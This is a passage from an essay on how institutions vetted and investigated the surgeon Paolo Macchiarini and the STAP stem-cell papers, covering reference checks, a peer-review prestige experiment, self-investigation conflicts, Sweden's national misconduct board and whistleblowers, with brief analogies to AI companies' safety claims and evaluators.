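Nobody had planned how to take references, so the most important ones arrived by chance. On 3 August 2010 Sven-Erik Dahlén, a lung researcher at the institute, was visiting relatives in the Pyrenees when Leo Fabbri, a professor of lung medicine in Modena, phoned to warn him about Macchiarini, whom Dahlén had never heard of. Dahlén made inquiries when he got home, and in 2016 he gave the hospital's investigator a report with the emails attached. For Better Science's *How Macchiarini was recruited to Karolinska*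 (2018) reproduces much of the report in translation.

Fabbri said the dean in Florence thought Macchiarini lacked judgement and did not care about ethical approvals. He also said that the CV contained incorrect information. Alvar Agusti, in Barcelona, told Dahlén by phone that his hospital had hired Macchiarini despite a critical letter from his previous employer in Hannover. Dahlén got the impression that Macchiarini had left mainly because of research operations without ethical approval. Tobias Welte, who wrote the Hannover letter, called him a brilliant surgeon with good research ideas who would not accept a team's decision about a patient.

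The favourable academic reference came from Martin Birchall in London. He had worked with Macchiarini on the 2008 windpipe operation and shared the credit for it, so he was partly judging his own work. The negative references weren't fully independent either, since Fabbri had suggested whom to call and Barcelona already had Welte's letter. But they came from three cities, and Agusti and Welte described different periods they had seen firsthand.

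The warnings lost detail as they moved up the institute. On 5 September Lars-Olaf Cardell, a professor in the department, wrote a blunt summary for two senior colleagues. He mentioned risky decisions to operate, doubts about the CV and Macchiarini's "reluctance in dealing with the truth". Two days later the head of department, Li Felländer-Tsai, sent the vice-chancellor an update that described "a complex mixed picture". She named the critics and reported difficulties with teamwork, but did not mention the CV. She wrote that it was hard to evaluate the criticisms of his morals and of the risks he took. Heckscher and colleagues found that the vice-chancellor didn't ask for a fuller report, and that the content of the references never reached the case file or the Recruitment Committee, the only body responsible for weighing it.

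Outside endorsements made it harder to reject Macchiarini. Cardell wrote that colleagues feared turning him down would harm their cooperation with London, which had chosen to back him wholeheartedly. On 20 September, two days before the committee was due to consider the case, the governor of Tuscany wrote to the institute that Macchiarini's integrity "has never been questioned". A committee at the University of Florence had questioned his CV the previous December.

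According to Karolinska Institutet's own account of his press conference, Heckscher told reporters that he had never seen such negative references and doubted that the institute would have hired Macchiarini if anyone had looked into them. He was a little more careful in the written report, where he acknowledged that bad references did not by themselves make the appointment wrong but said that the institute should have investigated before deciding.

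Macchiarini's post was split between the institute and Karolinska University Hospital, which also had to approve him. Its staff watched him perform a test operation and were impressed. Nobody had doubted his surgical skill, but critics doubted his choice of patients and his honesty, which a single operation could not test. Kjell Asplund, a professor emeritus of medicine who led the hospital's own inquiry, found that the hospital sought references on his clinical work very late and then suppressed the warnings, partly under pressure from the institute. He described a "bandwagon effect", in which people thought it important to join something that was already moving.

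Hans Wigzell, vice-chancellor from 1995 to 2003, blamed individuals. In Science|Business' *Karolinska sharply criticised in enquiry into Macchiarini misconduct case* (2016), he said that with a vice-chancellor involved, the people below "became a bit looser at following the rules". Bengt Gerdin, the surgeon who investigated Macchiarini's papers for the institute, by contrast thought that the university lacked routines for catching such a person, and that there was "no shame" in being seduced by a very intelligent scientist. Wigzell's remark applies more generally, because when a powerful person endorses a claim, subordinates may both believe it more and stop doing the checks that could prove it wrong.

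### The extensions of 2013 and 2015

By 2013 the institute could look at Macchiarini's work in Stockholm instead of relying on references. One of his three patients there had died within four months of the operation, and another had needed constant hospital care since 2012. The hospital stopped the transplants and, in November, ended his employment. Asplund found that the institute had pressed the hospital to keep him.

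The institute extended Macchiarini's visiting professorship without evaluating his work. The department asked him to describe what he had achieved, had the description translated and used it in the proposal to the Recruitment Committee. According to Heckscher, the discussion covered only the terms of the contract, not whether he should stay. There were other reasons to pause, including his arrest in Italy in autumn 2012, although Italian courts later cleared him of the charges.

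The 2015 extension is easier to defend. The institute again carried out no independent evaluation, but the vice-chancellor had just cleared Macchiarini of misconduct, and every expert consulted had ranked him first for a possible permanent chair. Heckscher and colleagues thought it not unreasonable to keep him for one more year while the institute considered the matter. But the experts' agreement may have been weaker evidence than it appeared. If they judged him mainly on his publications, as such panels usually do, they were relying on his own accounts of his results.

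The institute added to this circle by citing the Stockholm transplants as research successes when it reported on its use of research money. This improved the institute's reputation, which in turn made his operations seem more credible. The false impression harmed patients. Asplund thought that overly positive descriptions of the first patient's progress may have kept colleagues from questioning the next two transplants. The hospital held conferences of specialists before operating on the first two patients, but important expertise was missing and nobody discussed how good the scientific evidence was. The meetings ended up lending support to the operations.

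### Borrowed reputations in the STAP papers

Haruko Obokata had little reputation of her own when *Nature* accepted her papers, but her co-authors included Yoshiki Sasai, deputy director of her research centre, and Teruhiko Wakayama, a leading expert on cloning. After the retraction, The Japan Times quoted *Nature* as saying that some scientists had accepted STAP "based only on the reputation of Obokata's co-authors".

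That would have been a fair reason if the co-authors had examined her data. A famous name at the end of a paper suggests that an expert has looked at the notebooks, which a referee cannot do. *After Riken Confirms Misconduct in STAP Cell Papers, Obokata Haruko Fights Back* reports that RIKEN's investigators faulted senior co-authors for failing to verify the data before submission. *Nature*'s policy made a senior author responsible for ensuring that the original data were preserved and accurately represented in the paper. Obokata kept few notes and stored data on a private computer, according to *RIKEN Report Is Virtual Acid Bath of Criticism for Obokata*, a post on Knoepfler's blog. Even a casual request to see the raw records would have raised questions.

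RIKEN had already shown a similar lack of curiosity when it hired her. The Japan Times' *Hiring of Obokata under microscope* (2014) describes an outside panel's draft report on the research proposal in her application. An image that supposedly showed human cells was identical to one of mouse cells in her doctoral dissertation, and several passages matched a Harvard patent application on STAP cells. Another panel thought RIKEN had hired her in an unusual way because it wanted to surpass a Japanese rival's Nobel-winning method for making pluripotent cells. According to The Japan Times' *Reforming Riken* (2014), the same panel criticised Sasai's "excessive obsession with secrecy" about the project. Because of the secrecy, fewer colleagues could question the work, so his reputation counted for more.

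Austin Smith, a stem-cell biologist at Cambridge, wrote a commentary that *Nature* printed beside the papers. To readers, it looked like another expert's endorsement. When Smith withdrew it, he said it "was based on the accuracy and reproducibility of their data", according to Retraction Watch. He had explained why the result would matter if it were true, but he had no separate evidence that it was.

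### Measuring the effect of a famous name

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested experimentally how much an author's name affects referees. Case histories cannot show this, because nobody knows how referees would have treated the same paper from a stranger. The experiment used a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who were at the same American university. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42.

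The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to referee the paper. The team assigned each institution a single version, so that colleagues would not see different ones, and kept the paper offline until the experiment was over. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author. Those who agreed to review then received the same manuscript with only Smith named as author, only Inoua named, or no author named.

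| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |

Almost three times as many referees rejected the paper under Inoua's name as under Smith's. Referees also scored, among other things, whether the data supported the conclusions. Smith's name raised that score and Inoua's lowered it, although all the referees saw the same data. They had the whole manuscript, so they had less reason to rely on a laureate's reputation than someone who had seen only the title. Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the judge has not assessed.

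In two further groups, the invitation named the author. Of the people who replied, 39% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 31% when it named no one and 29% when it named Inoua, the unknown author. Referees who knew Inoua's name when they agreed were milder than those who learned it later. This reduced his disadvantage until it was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained.

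The study used one paper, one journal and one pair of names, so it can't show how large the effect is elsewhere. According to a post from Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, referees may also have guessed Inoua's ethnicity from his name, so the extra rejections may not all be due to low status. This matters less for the comparison between Smith's name and no name, which is the one relevant to celebrated scientists.

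*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the prestige of the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence that either mattered. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that people new to a conference published less often where referees could see authors' names. Conferences choose their own review systems, though, so something else about them might explain the difference. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are rare and can reach incompatible conclusions. The evidence fits a strong effect for a very famous individual and a much weaker one for a university's name.

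### Counting endorsements that copy one another

Several endorsements can provide no more evidence than one, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a surprising claim starts with a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. If an expert who examines such claims endorses 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, an endorsement is three times as likely when the claim is true, so it triples the odds.

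After one endorsement, the odds that the claim is true are 3 to 19, or about 14%. A second endorsement, from an expert who examined the evidence separately, raises them to 9 to 19, or 32%, and a third raises them to 27 to 19, or about 59%.

Now suppose that the second and third experts endorse the claim only because the first one did. They would have endorsed it whether it was true or false, so the chance that it is true stays at 14%, although a reader still counts three experts in favour. Partial copying also removes much of the value of the later endorsements. If each later expert copies the first expert half the time and judges independently otherwise, the chance reaches only about 22%.

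A reader of the STAP papers in January 2014 could have counted *Nature*, Sasai, Wakayama and Smith as four endorsements, but all four depended largely on data from Obokata. Even the replications that had reassured *Nature*'s editors came from the co-authors' own laboratories. Macchiarini's supporters had a similar problem. *The Lancet* relied on his account of the 2008 operation, and Birchall had been part of the team. The Stockholm researchers had seen him operate, but they had no independent knowledge of how the Barcelona patient was doing.

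An editor can also count one reputation twice. If a famous name makes the editor more hopeful and the referees more generous, a favourable report partly reflects a reputation the editor has already counted. Huber and colleagues recommend hiding the authors' names from referees, which keeps the names from influencing the reports. This works less well when the work is already online or only one laboratory could have done it.

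### When reputation is good evidence

There is a strong case for relying on reputation, because nobody can repeat every experiment or read every medical file, and people who have been right before are more likely to be right again. Distrust can also do harm. Felländer-Tsai told the vice-chancellor that Sweden's first kidney and liver transplants had brought great benefit, although some patients died on the operating table, and that such work takes an unusual personality. Former colleagues may also be rivals, and Macchiarini told her that he was the victim of an academic feud. Asplund, who severely criticized the hiring, still did not want Swedish hospitals to stop recruiting exceptional people.

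Relying on a scientist's reputation works best for ordinary claims. If a good reputation multiplies the odds that a result is true by 20, a routine result that began at 50% rises to about 95%, and checking it further may be a waste of time. A result that began at one in a thousand rises to only about 2%. The scientist is equally trustworthy in both cases, but the second claim still needs a lot of evidence. The claim that a little acid could turn mature cells into embryo-like ones was much closer to the second kind, so editors shouldn't have given Sasai's reputation so much weight.

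How much a reputation counts as evidence also depends on whether anyone tested the earlier successes. Macchiarini's fame rested on the Barcelona operation, and Rasko and Power point out that its supposed success helped to justify giving other patients the same procedure. Nobody outside the team had examined the first patient before the praise began. A reputation for one thing also does not automatically carry over to another. If outsiders have tested many of an AI company's capability claims and found them accurate, that is a good reason to believe its next capability claim, but a much weaker reason to believe a safety claim that only the company can test.

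Managers often can't judge a specialist field themselves, so they have to rely on somebody's reputation. Medical Brief, summarising a *Guardian* account, says that few people at the Karolinska Institute knew enough about windpipe surgery to appreciate the objections of Pierre Delaere, a professor of respiratory surgery in Leuven. He had published them in major journals, including *The Lancet*. The institute's managers had experts on both sides. An outside surgeon with access to the patients' records could have helped them decide, especially before a second patient received a plastic windpipe.

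Some checks require no expertise. Sergio Romagnani, a retired Florence professor, later said that he and six other specialists had reviewed Macchiarini's CV in December 2009. They concluded that Macchiarini had never worked as a full professor at a foreign university, according to Romagnani's account quoted in For Better Science. The dean kept their report confidential. In September 2010 the Karolinska Institute asked Macchiarini for certificates to support three key points on the same CV, and they had not arrived when Cardell wrote his summary.

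## Institutions that investigate themselves

When someone accuses a scientist of misconduct, the scientist's employer usually investigates. This has practical advantages, because the employer holds the notebooks, can order staff to answer questions and can dismiss people. But it also creates a conflict of interest, because the employer benefits from a celebrated claim while people believe it and suffers much of the harm when they stop.

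This can bias even a leader who isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose a finding of misconduct would do a university 10 units of damage through lost grants and embarrassment. Clearing a guilty researcher would do no damage if the matter ended there, but 40 units if outsiders later exposed it. If the university considered only the damage to itself, it would do better to clear the researcher whenever the chance of exposure was below one in four. Few vice-chancellors would calculate like this, but when the evidence is doubtful, the same preference can still influence their judgement. The calculation also leaves out any harm to patients.

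### What the Karolinska Institute stood to gain and lose

The Karolinska Institute and Karolinska University Hospital hired Macchiarini as part of a plan to build a centre for advanced airway surgery. His first plastic windpipe transplant, in June 2011, made headlines around the world. The institute cited the operations in its press releases, research applications and reports on research funding, as Heckscher pointed out at a press conference that the institute reported on. The Swedish Research Council and the Swedish Heart-Lung Foundation funded Macchiarini.

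According to Heckscher and colleagues, both vice-chancellors of the period, Harriet Wallberg-Henriksson until the end of 2012 and Anders Hamsten after her, made clear that they wanted a permanent chair for Macchiarini. Swedish rules also made the vice-chancellor responsible for investigating suspected misconduct. From 2013, Hamsten was therefore responsible for judging any accusation against Macchiarini while also trying to keep him.

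Hamsten resigned in 2016, as did the dean of research, an adviser to the vice-chancellor and the chairman of the board, according to Karolinska Institutet's timeline. The Heart-Lung Foundation asked for 1.1 million kronor back that year. Times Higher Education's *Karolinska Institute scandal* (2016) reports that the higher education minister removed the institute's board, and that Hamsten and Wallberg-Henriksson lost their places in the Nobel Assembly, which awards the prize in medicine. The minister also dismissed Wallberg-Henriksson from her new job as head of the Swedish Higher Education Authority, the body that supervises universities. Until then, the Authority would have had to examine a decision by its own head if it had investigated the affair.

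### Operations that went ahead as emergency care

Macchiarini put plastic windpipes into three patients at the hospital between June 2011 and July 2013, and one of them received two. Asplund's inquiry, which the hospital commissioned, describes a 36-year-old man whose doctors in Iceland suspected that a rare windpipe cancer had returned, a 30-year-old American man with a rare windpipe cancer, and a 22-year-old Turkish woman. Her windpipe had been severely injured during surgery to stop her hands from sweating.

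A Swedish team that wants to try a new treatment on patients normally submits a research plan to an ethical review board. If the treatment involves unapproved medicines, the team also needs a permit from the Medical Products Agency. Karolinska University Hospital neither submitted a plan nor obtained a permit. It classed the operations as care on a "vital indication", meaning an attempt to save a patient with no other option, and called this compassionate use. According to the hospital's *Fallet Macchiarini* (2016), the full Swedish report of Asplund's inquiry, informal contacts with the authorities led to the conclusion that no permits were necessary. Most of these contacts were by phone, so people could later disagree about what the authorities had said.

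The emergency argument fails because there was time to ask an ethics board. Asplund found that none of the three patients faced an immediate threat to life before surgery, though cancer would very likely have killed the two men eventually and infections seriously endangered the woman. The Swedish Prosecution Authority also concluded that none of the cases was acute, although all three patients needed treatment fairly soon.

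Calling the operations compassionate use doesn't help the hospital's case much either. In *Statement of opinion on assignment ref. 2-2184/2014*, his report to the institute on Macchiarini's papers, Gerdin (2015) explained that the term formally applies in Europe only to certain unregistered medicines, and that a doctor needs official permission to rely on it. Swedish law also counts development work on a scientific basis as research. In Gerdin's view, the operations became research as soon as someone planned to publish them. A report of the first operation, published in *The Lancet* in November 2011, stated that the team had an ethical permit. The team had none, and the hospital argued that the operation didn't need one.

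Asplund thought it very unlikely that a review board would have approved the operations. Nobody had tested the combination of plastic, bone marrow cells and growth-stimulating drugs in whole animals. The surgeons used three different plastics in four transplants, which suggested to him that they knew too little about the material to put it into people. He found a signed consent form for only the first patient, and its wording made it impossible for the patient to understand what he was agreeing to. All three patients developed large blood clots, and Asplund could not rule out that the drugs contributed.

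An ethics committee might still have approved the operations. Careggi University Hospital in Florence told *The BMJ* that its committee had approved five windpipe transplants by Macchiarini as compassionate treatment. Rasko and Power write that all of his windpipe replacements there failed. A committee that sees only the surgeon's account of his earlier patients depends on that account being accurate, as a referee does. By September 2016, seven of the nine people who had received synthetic windpipes in Sweden and elsewhere had died, according to the BBC's *Paolo Macchiarini*.

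The division between university and hospital made it easier for everyone to assume that someone else had checked. Macchiarini worked 30 per cent of full time for each employer. At the hospital he belonged to the ear, nose and throat clinic but performed three of the four transplants in the thoracic surgery department, so even there it was unclear who supervised him. The university treated the operations as its own research when it applied for money. But when the question of permits arose, Hamsten said that the hospital had decided to operate and that its decisions "did not address research aspects", as Karolinska Institutet reported in 2015.

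The inquiries divided the blame differently. Heckscher and colleagues held the hospital unequivocally responsible for the operations, but thought the institute should have made sure the rules were followed once it was clear there would be a second patient. Asplund held the surgeon and the heads of the two departments responsible, and found that the hospital had been too dependent on the institute and too willing to join in defending Macchiarini. *Macchiarini investigations outcome*, published by For Better Science, complained that each inquiry put most of the blame on the other institution. That is unfair to Asplund, who concluded that the hospital had broken the rules on research, medicines and patient information. But responsibility has remained split between the two institutions. In 2023 the institute told *The BMJ* that it had investigated Macchiarini's papers but not his operations,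 because he had operated as an employee of the hospital.

The delay also closed off one way of enforcing the law. The four doctors who complained in 2014 pointed out that Macchiarini had no permits, but the institute did not examine this because the definition of misconduct it used did not cover breaches of the laws on ethical review and medicines. The Medical Products Agency and the health inspectorate reported the hospital to the police in April and June 2015. Prosecutors dropped both cases on 19 August because the time limit had expired. If the institute had passed the complaint on in 2014, prosecutors might at least have been able to pursue the last operation.

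### Six allegations and one outside expert

Heckscher and colleagues counted six allegations of scientific misconduct against Macchiarini. The institute took no action on some, sent others to its own ethics committee and hired an outside investigator for others. Heckscher's team found no rule that predicted its choice. The Higher Education Ordinance directed the institute to turn to the Central Ethical Review Board, a national body with an expert group on misconduct, but it never did.

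Pierre Delaere, the Belgian critic of the windpipes, complained in June 2014. The ethics committee replied the following March that his points concerned scientific theory and that he had not substantiated his accusation of misconduct. Karolinska Institutet's *Professor acquitted of scientific misconduct* (2015) announced the acquittal in April. Whether plastic can become a living windpipe is partly a theoretical question, but the hospital's records showed whether it had done so in three patients.

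The four Stockholm doctors used those records as evidence against Macchiarini. Their first complaint, in June 2014, concerned a paper about artificial gullets in rats. Their second, in August, compared six papers on the windpipes with what had happened to the patients, and came with 54 appendices. The institute did not commission Gerdin until late November. Gerdin's correspondence shows that in January 2015 Macchiarini had still not responded to the second complaint, which his department had only recently been due to receive. The poor procedure was unfair to Macchiarini as well as to the doctors. Heckscher and colleagues criticised the institute for leaving him uninformed of one case for about six months.

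Gerdin was supposed to finish by 15 January 2015. A week before the deadline he told Hamsten that he could give only a preliminary assessment from "fragmentary material", and asked for all the patients' medical records and the department's research documents. His log then records a long wait:

- In late January he offered to read the digital records at the hospital with its staff present, to be sure that nothing was missing. He did not get permission, and had to assume that the paper copies were complete.
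- The hospital's papers reached him in late February. In March he wrote that some were still missing.
- Macchiarini's reply to a request made in mid-January came on 6 April. Six days later Gerdin wrote to ask whether Macchiarini had really understood what he was supposed to send.
- The last pathology results arrived in mid-April, a month before Gerdin submitted his report.

The department should have had the research documents, since the rules required it to archive them for ten years. When Heckscher's team asked about them in 2016, the department could not fully account for them and explained that Macchiarini's group had left.

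Gerdin found misconduct in all seven papers. The 2011 *Lancet* paper described the first patient's condition after five months, although nobody had examined him at that point. A later article said that a patient was doing well at twelve months, although he was extremely ill at the time. Another left out that one patient had needed a second operation because the material failed. A fourth mentioned minor complications but not the major ones that led to a patient's death. Gerdin thought the pattern strongly suggested that the omissions were deliberate.

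Gerdin also pointed out that three of the four complainants were co-authors of one of the papers they reported, and that one of them, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo, had supplied the description of the patient for the 2011 paper. He thought they should have known about some of the defects when the papers went to the journals. He was surely right not to let this affect his view of the allegations, because a false statement about a patient is false whoever reports it. But their involvement shows that people inside the institution had the relevant facts years before it investigated.

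### The acquittal and its reversal

Macchiarini called the report "a potential disastrous miscarriage of justice" and disputed that Gerdin had seen the necessary material, according to Research Professional News' *Karolinska surgeon denounces misconduct allegation* (2015). In June 2015 he and his co-authors sent the institute more than 1,000 pages of comments and documents, including records from the first patient's doctors in Iceland. On 28 August Hamsten cleared Macchiarini, saying that Gerdin had lacked significant data on two of the patients and that the new records showed the published description of the first patient was correct on the crucial points. He told Macchiarini to send corrections to some of the journals.

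Hamsten did not show the new records to Gerdin, the expert who had lacked them. An accused researcher has every right to produce records late, and they can change a verdict, but showing them to Gerdin was the obvious next step. Heckscher and colleagues thought Hamsten should have done so, since the records were his main reason for rejecting Gerdin's conclusion, and they called his decision poorly justified. Gerdin later obtained the records on his own initiative, and in December 2015 he wrote to Hamsten that he stood by his finding.

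Hamsten distinguished between acting without due care and committing misconduct, but the Swedish Research Council's definition of misconduct covered false or distorted results produced "deliberately or out of negligence". The institute had cited this definition when it declined to look at the permits. Under it, carelessness was no defence if the results were false, so the acquittal depended entirely on the claim that the papers were essentially accurate, which Gerdin had not had a chance to check.

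Gerdin came from another university, but the institute chose him, wrote his assignment, gathered his evidence and decided what to do with his conclusion. An AI company that hires an outside evaluator can keep the same four powers. The Swedish Research Council, which had its own money at stake, reacted differently. It stopped funding Macchiarini in June 2015, nearly six weeks after Gerdin reported, because it considered him clearly unsuitable for its grants.

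Swedish Television broadcast its three-part documentary on 13, 20 and 27 January 2016. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences demanded that the institute reopen the misconduct case. On 13 February Hamsten resigned and announced a new investigation because, he said, new information had raised questions about the data behind some of the articles. In *A New Investigation of Misconduct in Research on Artificial Tracheae*, a letter published in Sjukhusläkaren, the four doctors called the search for new evidence "a diversion tactic" and wrote that their 2014 complaint had been more than sufficient. Gerdin's report supports them, since he had reached his conclusion eight months before the broadcasts.

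The institute then sent the seven papers to the Central Ethical Review Board, whose expert group found misconduct in the rat study in September 2016. The Expert Group on Scientific Misconduct (2017) gave its opinion on the other six in October 2017, and remarked that the institute had cleared the researchers despite Gerdin's findings. In June 2018, almost four years after the doctors' complaint, the institute held seven researchers responsible for misconduct in the six papers (Karolinska Institutet, 2018). It considered another 31 authors blameworthy and cleared five.

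The institute's departing chairman, Lars Leijonborg, thanked the documentary maker, Bosse Lindquist, and called his films "pivotal", according to Nordic Life Science's *KI responds to the Heckscher report on Macchiarini*. The two inquiries of 2016 were much harsher than anything the institutions had produced before, although the institutions commissioned them too. Asplund's group interviewed more than 60 people, and nobody it approached refused. By then the public knew what had happened to the patients, so an evasive report would have damaged the hospital further. External inquiries work much better when the public already knows about the harm, but that happens only after someone else has exposed it.

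### Individuals or structure

Gerdin disagreed with Heckscher's team about what the affair revealed. He told Times Higher Education that "this terrible process took place in one single department out of 22 departments". Wigzell also blamed individuals, but thought the top of the institute had been too closed to information. Heckscher's team listed structural causes as well: a careless attitude to regulations, "a growing fixation on excellence", the institute's organisation, and the ambition to move research quickly into patient care.

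Asplund's explanation was closer to Heckscher's. He described a highly competitive hospital where staff were cautious about criticising their superiors. Umeå University's *Lacking respect of rules behind Macchiarini case* (2016) reports that he identified carelessness about rules, groupthink and a culture of secrecy as the main causes. Mikael Odenberg, who became chairman of the institute's board after the scandal, said in a statement published by Karolinska Institutet (2017) that "control was lost in the pursuit of scientific excellence".

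The two views are closer than the quotations suggest. Gerdin also wanted better rules for documenting research, hiring newcomers and handling allegations. A single department may explain the lost research records, but it was the vice-chancellor's office that acquitted Macchiarini, after two successive vice-chancellors had involved themselves in his career. "Fixation on excellence" is too vague to explain much by itself, but Asplund's comparison of the two institutions makes it more concrete. The institute wanted to bet on excellent researchers and star recruits, while the hospital's management aimed for continuous improvement and patient safety. The hospital managers who stopped Macchiarini in 2013 were responsible for patients and had seen the results.

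They also disagreed about punishment. Gerdin said it would be a scandal if the institute dismissed none of its own employees over the affair. Heckscher's team rejected the "primitive idea" that resigning is the only way to take responsibility, and thought that people who had learned from their mistakes might be worth keeping. Both views have merit. Leaders have little reason to avoid a cover-up if nobody is punished for it, but they have a strong reason to hide mistakes if admitting any mistake ends a career. It would make sense to punish concealment more severely than the original error.

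Later events suggest that the problem went beyond a few people. In November 2017 the Higher Education Authority criticised the institute for failing to investigate several suspicions against Macchiarini and for flaws in the investigations it did carry out. The authority said it would monitor the institute's reforms during 2018. According to Research Professional News' *Measures to prevent repeat of medical research scandal need more work*, the authority then criticised the institute for not fully implementing them.

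Odenberg instead concluded that the case gave universities even more responsibility to deal with misconduct themselves. Prosecutors had closed the first criminal investigation in October 2017 because, although they thought using the plastic windpipes had been negligent, they could not prove that other treatment would have spared the patients. Odenberg was right that a criminal court is a poor substitute for a misconduct inquiry, because a paper can be false even when nobody can prove what killed the patient. But this does not settle who should run the inquiry.

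### Sweden's national board

Since 2020 Swedish universities have had to refer suspected research misconduct to a national board (Npof). By law the board considers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed intentionally or through gross negligence. Individuals can also report cases to it directly. Npof's *Reporting suspected research misconduct* describes this option as a kind of check, so that cases do not end with the institution's own assessment. In the Macchiarini affair, it would have let the four doctors bypass the vice-chancellor.

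In July 2022 Murray and Wilmshurst filed a complaint about Macchiarini's five-year follow-up of the Barcelona patient. Fourteen months later, in September 2023, the board found Macchiarini, Philipp Jungebluth and Silvia Baiguera guilty of misconduct (Npof, *Beslut i fråga om oredlighet i forskning*, 2023). *The Lancet* retracted the follow-up and the original 2008 report five weeks after the ruling. Murray and Wilmshurst later also challenged the two *Biomaterials* papers. In October 2023 the board found misconduct in a 2012 paper on rat cells and plastic scaffolds, which *Biomaterials* retracted in January 2024.

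These rulings are good evidence that an outside body can settle cases that hospitals and journals have left open, though by 2022 it took little courage to find against Macchiarini. A case against a researcher whose university still admires him would be a harder test. The board makes its work easier to examine than the institute's was in 2015. Npof's *Årlig rapport 2024* (2025) includes statistics, short summaries of the cases it decided on their merits, and a chapter of information and comments from the universities.

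The board's remit still has gaps. It requires at least gross negligence, whereas ordinary negligence was enough under the definition Gerdin used, so a merely careless researcher may now escape a finding of misconduct. Institutions still investigate other breaches of good research practice. Operating without ethical approval, perhaps the most serious failure for the Stockholm patients, is not fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A team that falsely claims to have approval might be guilty of falsification, but the board would find it harder to act against a team that doesn't mention approval at all. The board also cannot make foreign universities hand over their cases.

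### Barcelona and London

Rasko and Power count 17 windpipe replacements that Macchiarini performed outside Stockholm, in countries including Spain, Italy, Russia, the UK and the US. They argue that other institutions kept his misconduct quiet more successfully than the Karolinska Institute did, because no combination of whistleblowers, journalists and public anger forced them to investigate. They call for full and independent inquiries.

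Hospital Clínic Barcelona told *The BMJ* that it was unfair to accuse it of protecting its reputation. It had set up an internal commission in 2016 to review Macchiarini's research there, and had cooperated with every authority since 2018. In 2019 its head of thoracic surgery, Laureano Molins, published a letter in *The Lancet* reporting that the transplant had failed. This is a substantial defence, because the hospital publicly reported facts that contradicted a famous 2008 paper about an operation performed there. But it did not declare the paper false or ask for its retraction, and *The Lancet* said that institutions were best placed to investigate. The hospital and the journal could therefore each wait for the other to act, until two outsiders took the matter to Sweden.

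Macchiarini was an honorary professor at University College London from 2010 to 2015, according to *UCL's Research Misconduct Network* (Murray and Wilmshurst, 2026). The university found faults in Martin Birchall's paper about a child's windpipe and attributed them to error. Rasko and Power add that it did not publish this conclusion or ask *The Lancet* to correct the paper.

In 2016 the university commissioned a special inquiry into its work on engineered airways. The inquiry's members acknowledged that they were "not experts in airway transplantation" and concentrated on governance and regulatory approval. They reported the following year that they had found some mistakes but nothing major. Rasko and Power think an inquiry with this scope was bound to miss the main questions of whether doctors had cared for the patients properly and whether researchers had reported the cases accurately.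 They cite Shauna Davison, a 15-year-old who received a windpipe in 2012 and died two weeks later when it collapsed. Some journal articles, grant applications and other documents described her transplant as a success, or attributed her death to unknown or unrelated causes.

The university replied that it had been open and transparent, that the inquiry was independent and thorough, and that it had acted on every recommendation. It said clinical care and compassionate use were matters for the hospitals and their regulators, outside the inquiry's scope. Great Ormond Street Hospital, the university's clinical partner, replied that the same inquiry had found no concerns about the hospital and had described its process for considering compassionate treatment as robust. It added that it had published the results of Shauna's treatment. The two replies are hard to reconcile, because the hospital relied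 on the inquiry as reassurance about compassionate treatment, while the university said the inquiry had not covered it. As in Stockholm, the university answered for the research and the hospital for the patients, and it is unclear who had checked whether the published accounts matched what had happened to the patients.

Murray and Wilmshurst wrote in August 2026 that senior officials at the university were still failing to deal with misconduct connected with the windpipes. They also reported that, in the previous few weeks, the university had removed news articles and reports mentioning Macchiarini from its website, and they have kept copies of many of the articles. They suspect the university was trying to hide its connection with him, but acknowledge that this is speculation. Universities also delete old pages for routine reasons.

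## Whistleblowers in hospitals and AI labs

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the institution. Insiders exposed both Hwang and Macchiarini while their employers were still proud of them. In 2014 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that includes most European states, similarly defined a whistleblower as anyone who reports a threat or harm to the public interest in the context of their work for a company or public body. The European Court of Human Rights cites this definition but has declined to adopt an abstract one of its own.

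Whistleblowers are easy to confuse with critics, leakers and rivals. A critic argues from evidence available to outsiders. One critic, the Belgian surgeon Pierre Delaere, wrote to the Karolinska Institute in September 2011, three months after the first operation with a plastic windpipe, that he could not find "one word of evidence" of regeneration by stem cells. *A Star Surgeon Left a Trail of Dead Patients*, a 2018 opinion essay that tells the story from the whistleblowers' side, quotes the letter. Delaere was right, and his job in Leuven did not depend on the institute. But he had no access to the Stockholm patients' files, so managers could treat his letter as one expert's opinion against another's.

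A leaker gives confidential material to people who have no right to it, usually reporters. Some leakers are whistleblowers, but others only want to embarrass a colleague. A whistleblower who writes to the head of department is not leaking.

A rival gains if the accused person is discredited, which is a reason to check a rival's complaint carefully but does not make it false. In spring 2014 Macchiarini accused Karl-Henrik Grinnemo, a heart surgeon who had applied for a grant with him, of using his data without permission. In the same months Grinnemo and three colleagues were accusing Macchiarini of misreporting his patients' condition. Each man could call the other a rival, so the complaints could be judged only by checking the records.

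### When the proof is confidential

To be believed, whistleblowers usually have to show evidence that their employer is entitled to keep secret, such as a patient's file, a client's tax return or the log of an experiment. The employer can call that disclosure an offence, but it can also dismiss an accusation made without the evidence as unfounded.

European judges have dealt with this problem repeatedly. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of Raphaël Halet, who had worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and had given a journalist confidential tax documents. According to a summary on legalblog.ie, the court explained that whistleblowers need special protection because employees owe their employer loyalty and discretion, and sometimes secrecy by law, but also depend on that employer for their living and risk retaliation. According to Lexploria, a legal database,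 the Luxembourg courts thought that the public interest in the documents did not outweigh the harm to the firm and that a €1,000 fine was proportionate. The European court disagreed and found that the conviction had violated Halet's freedom of expression.

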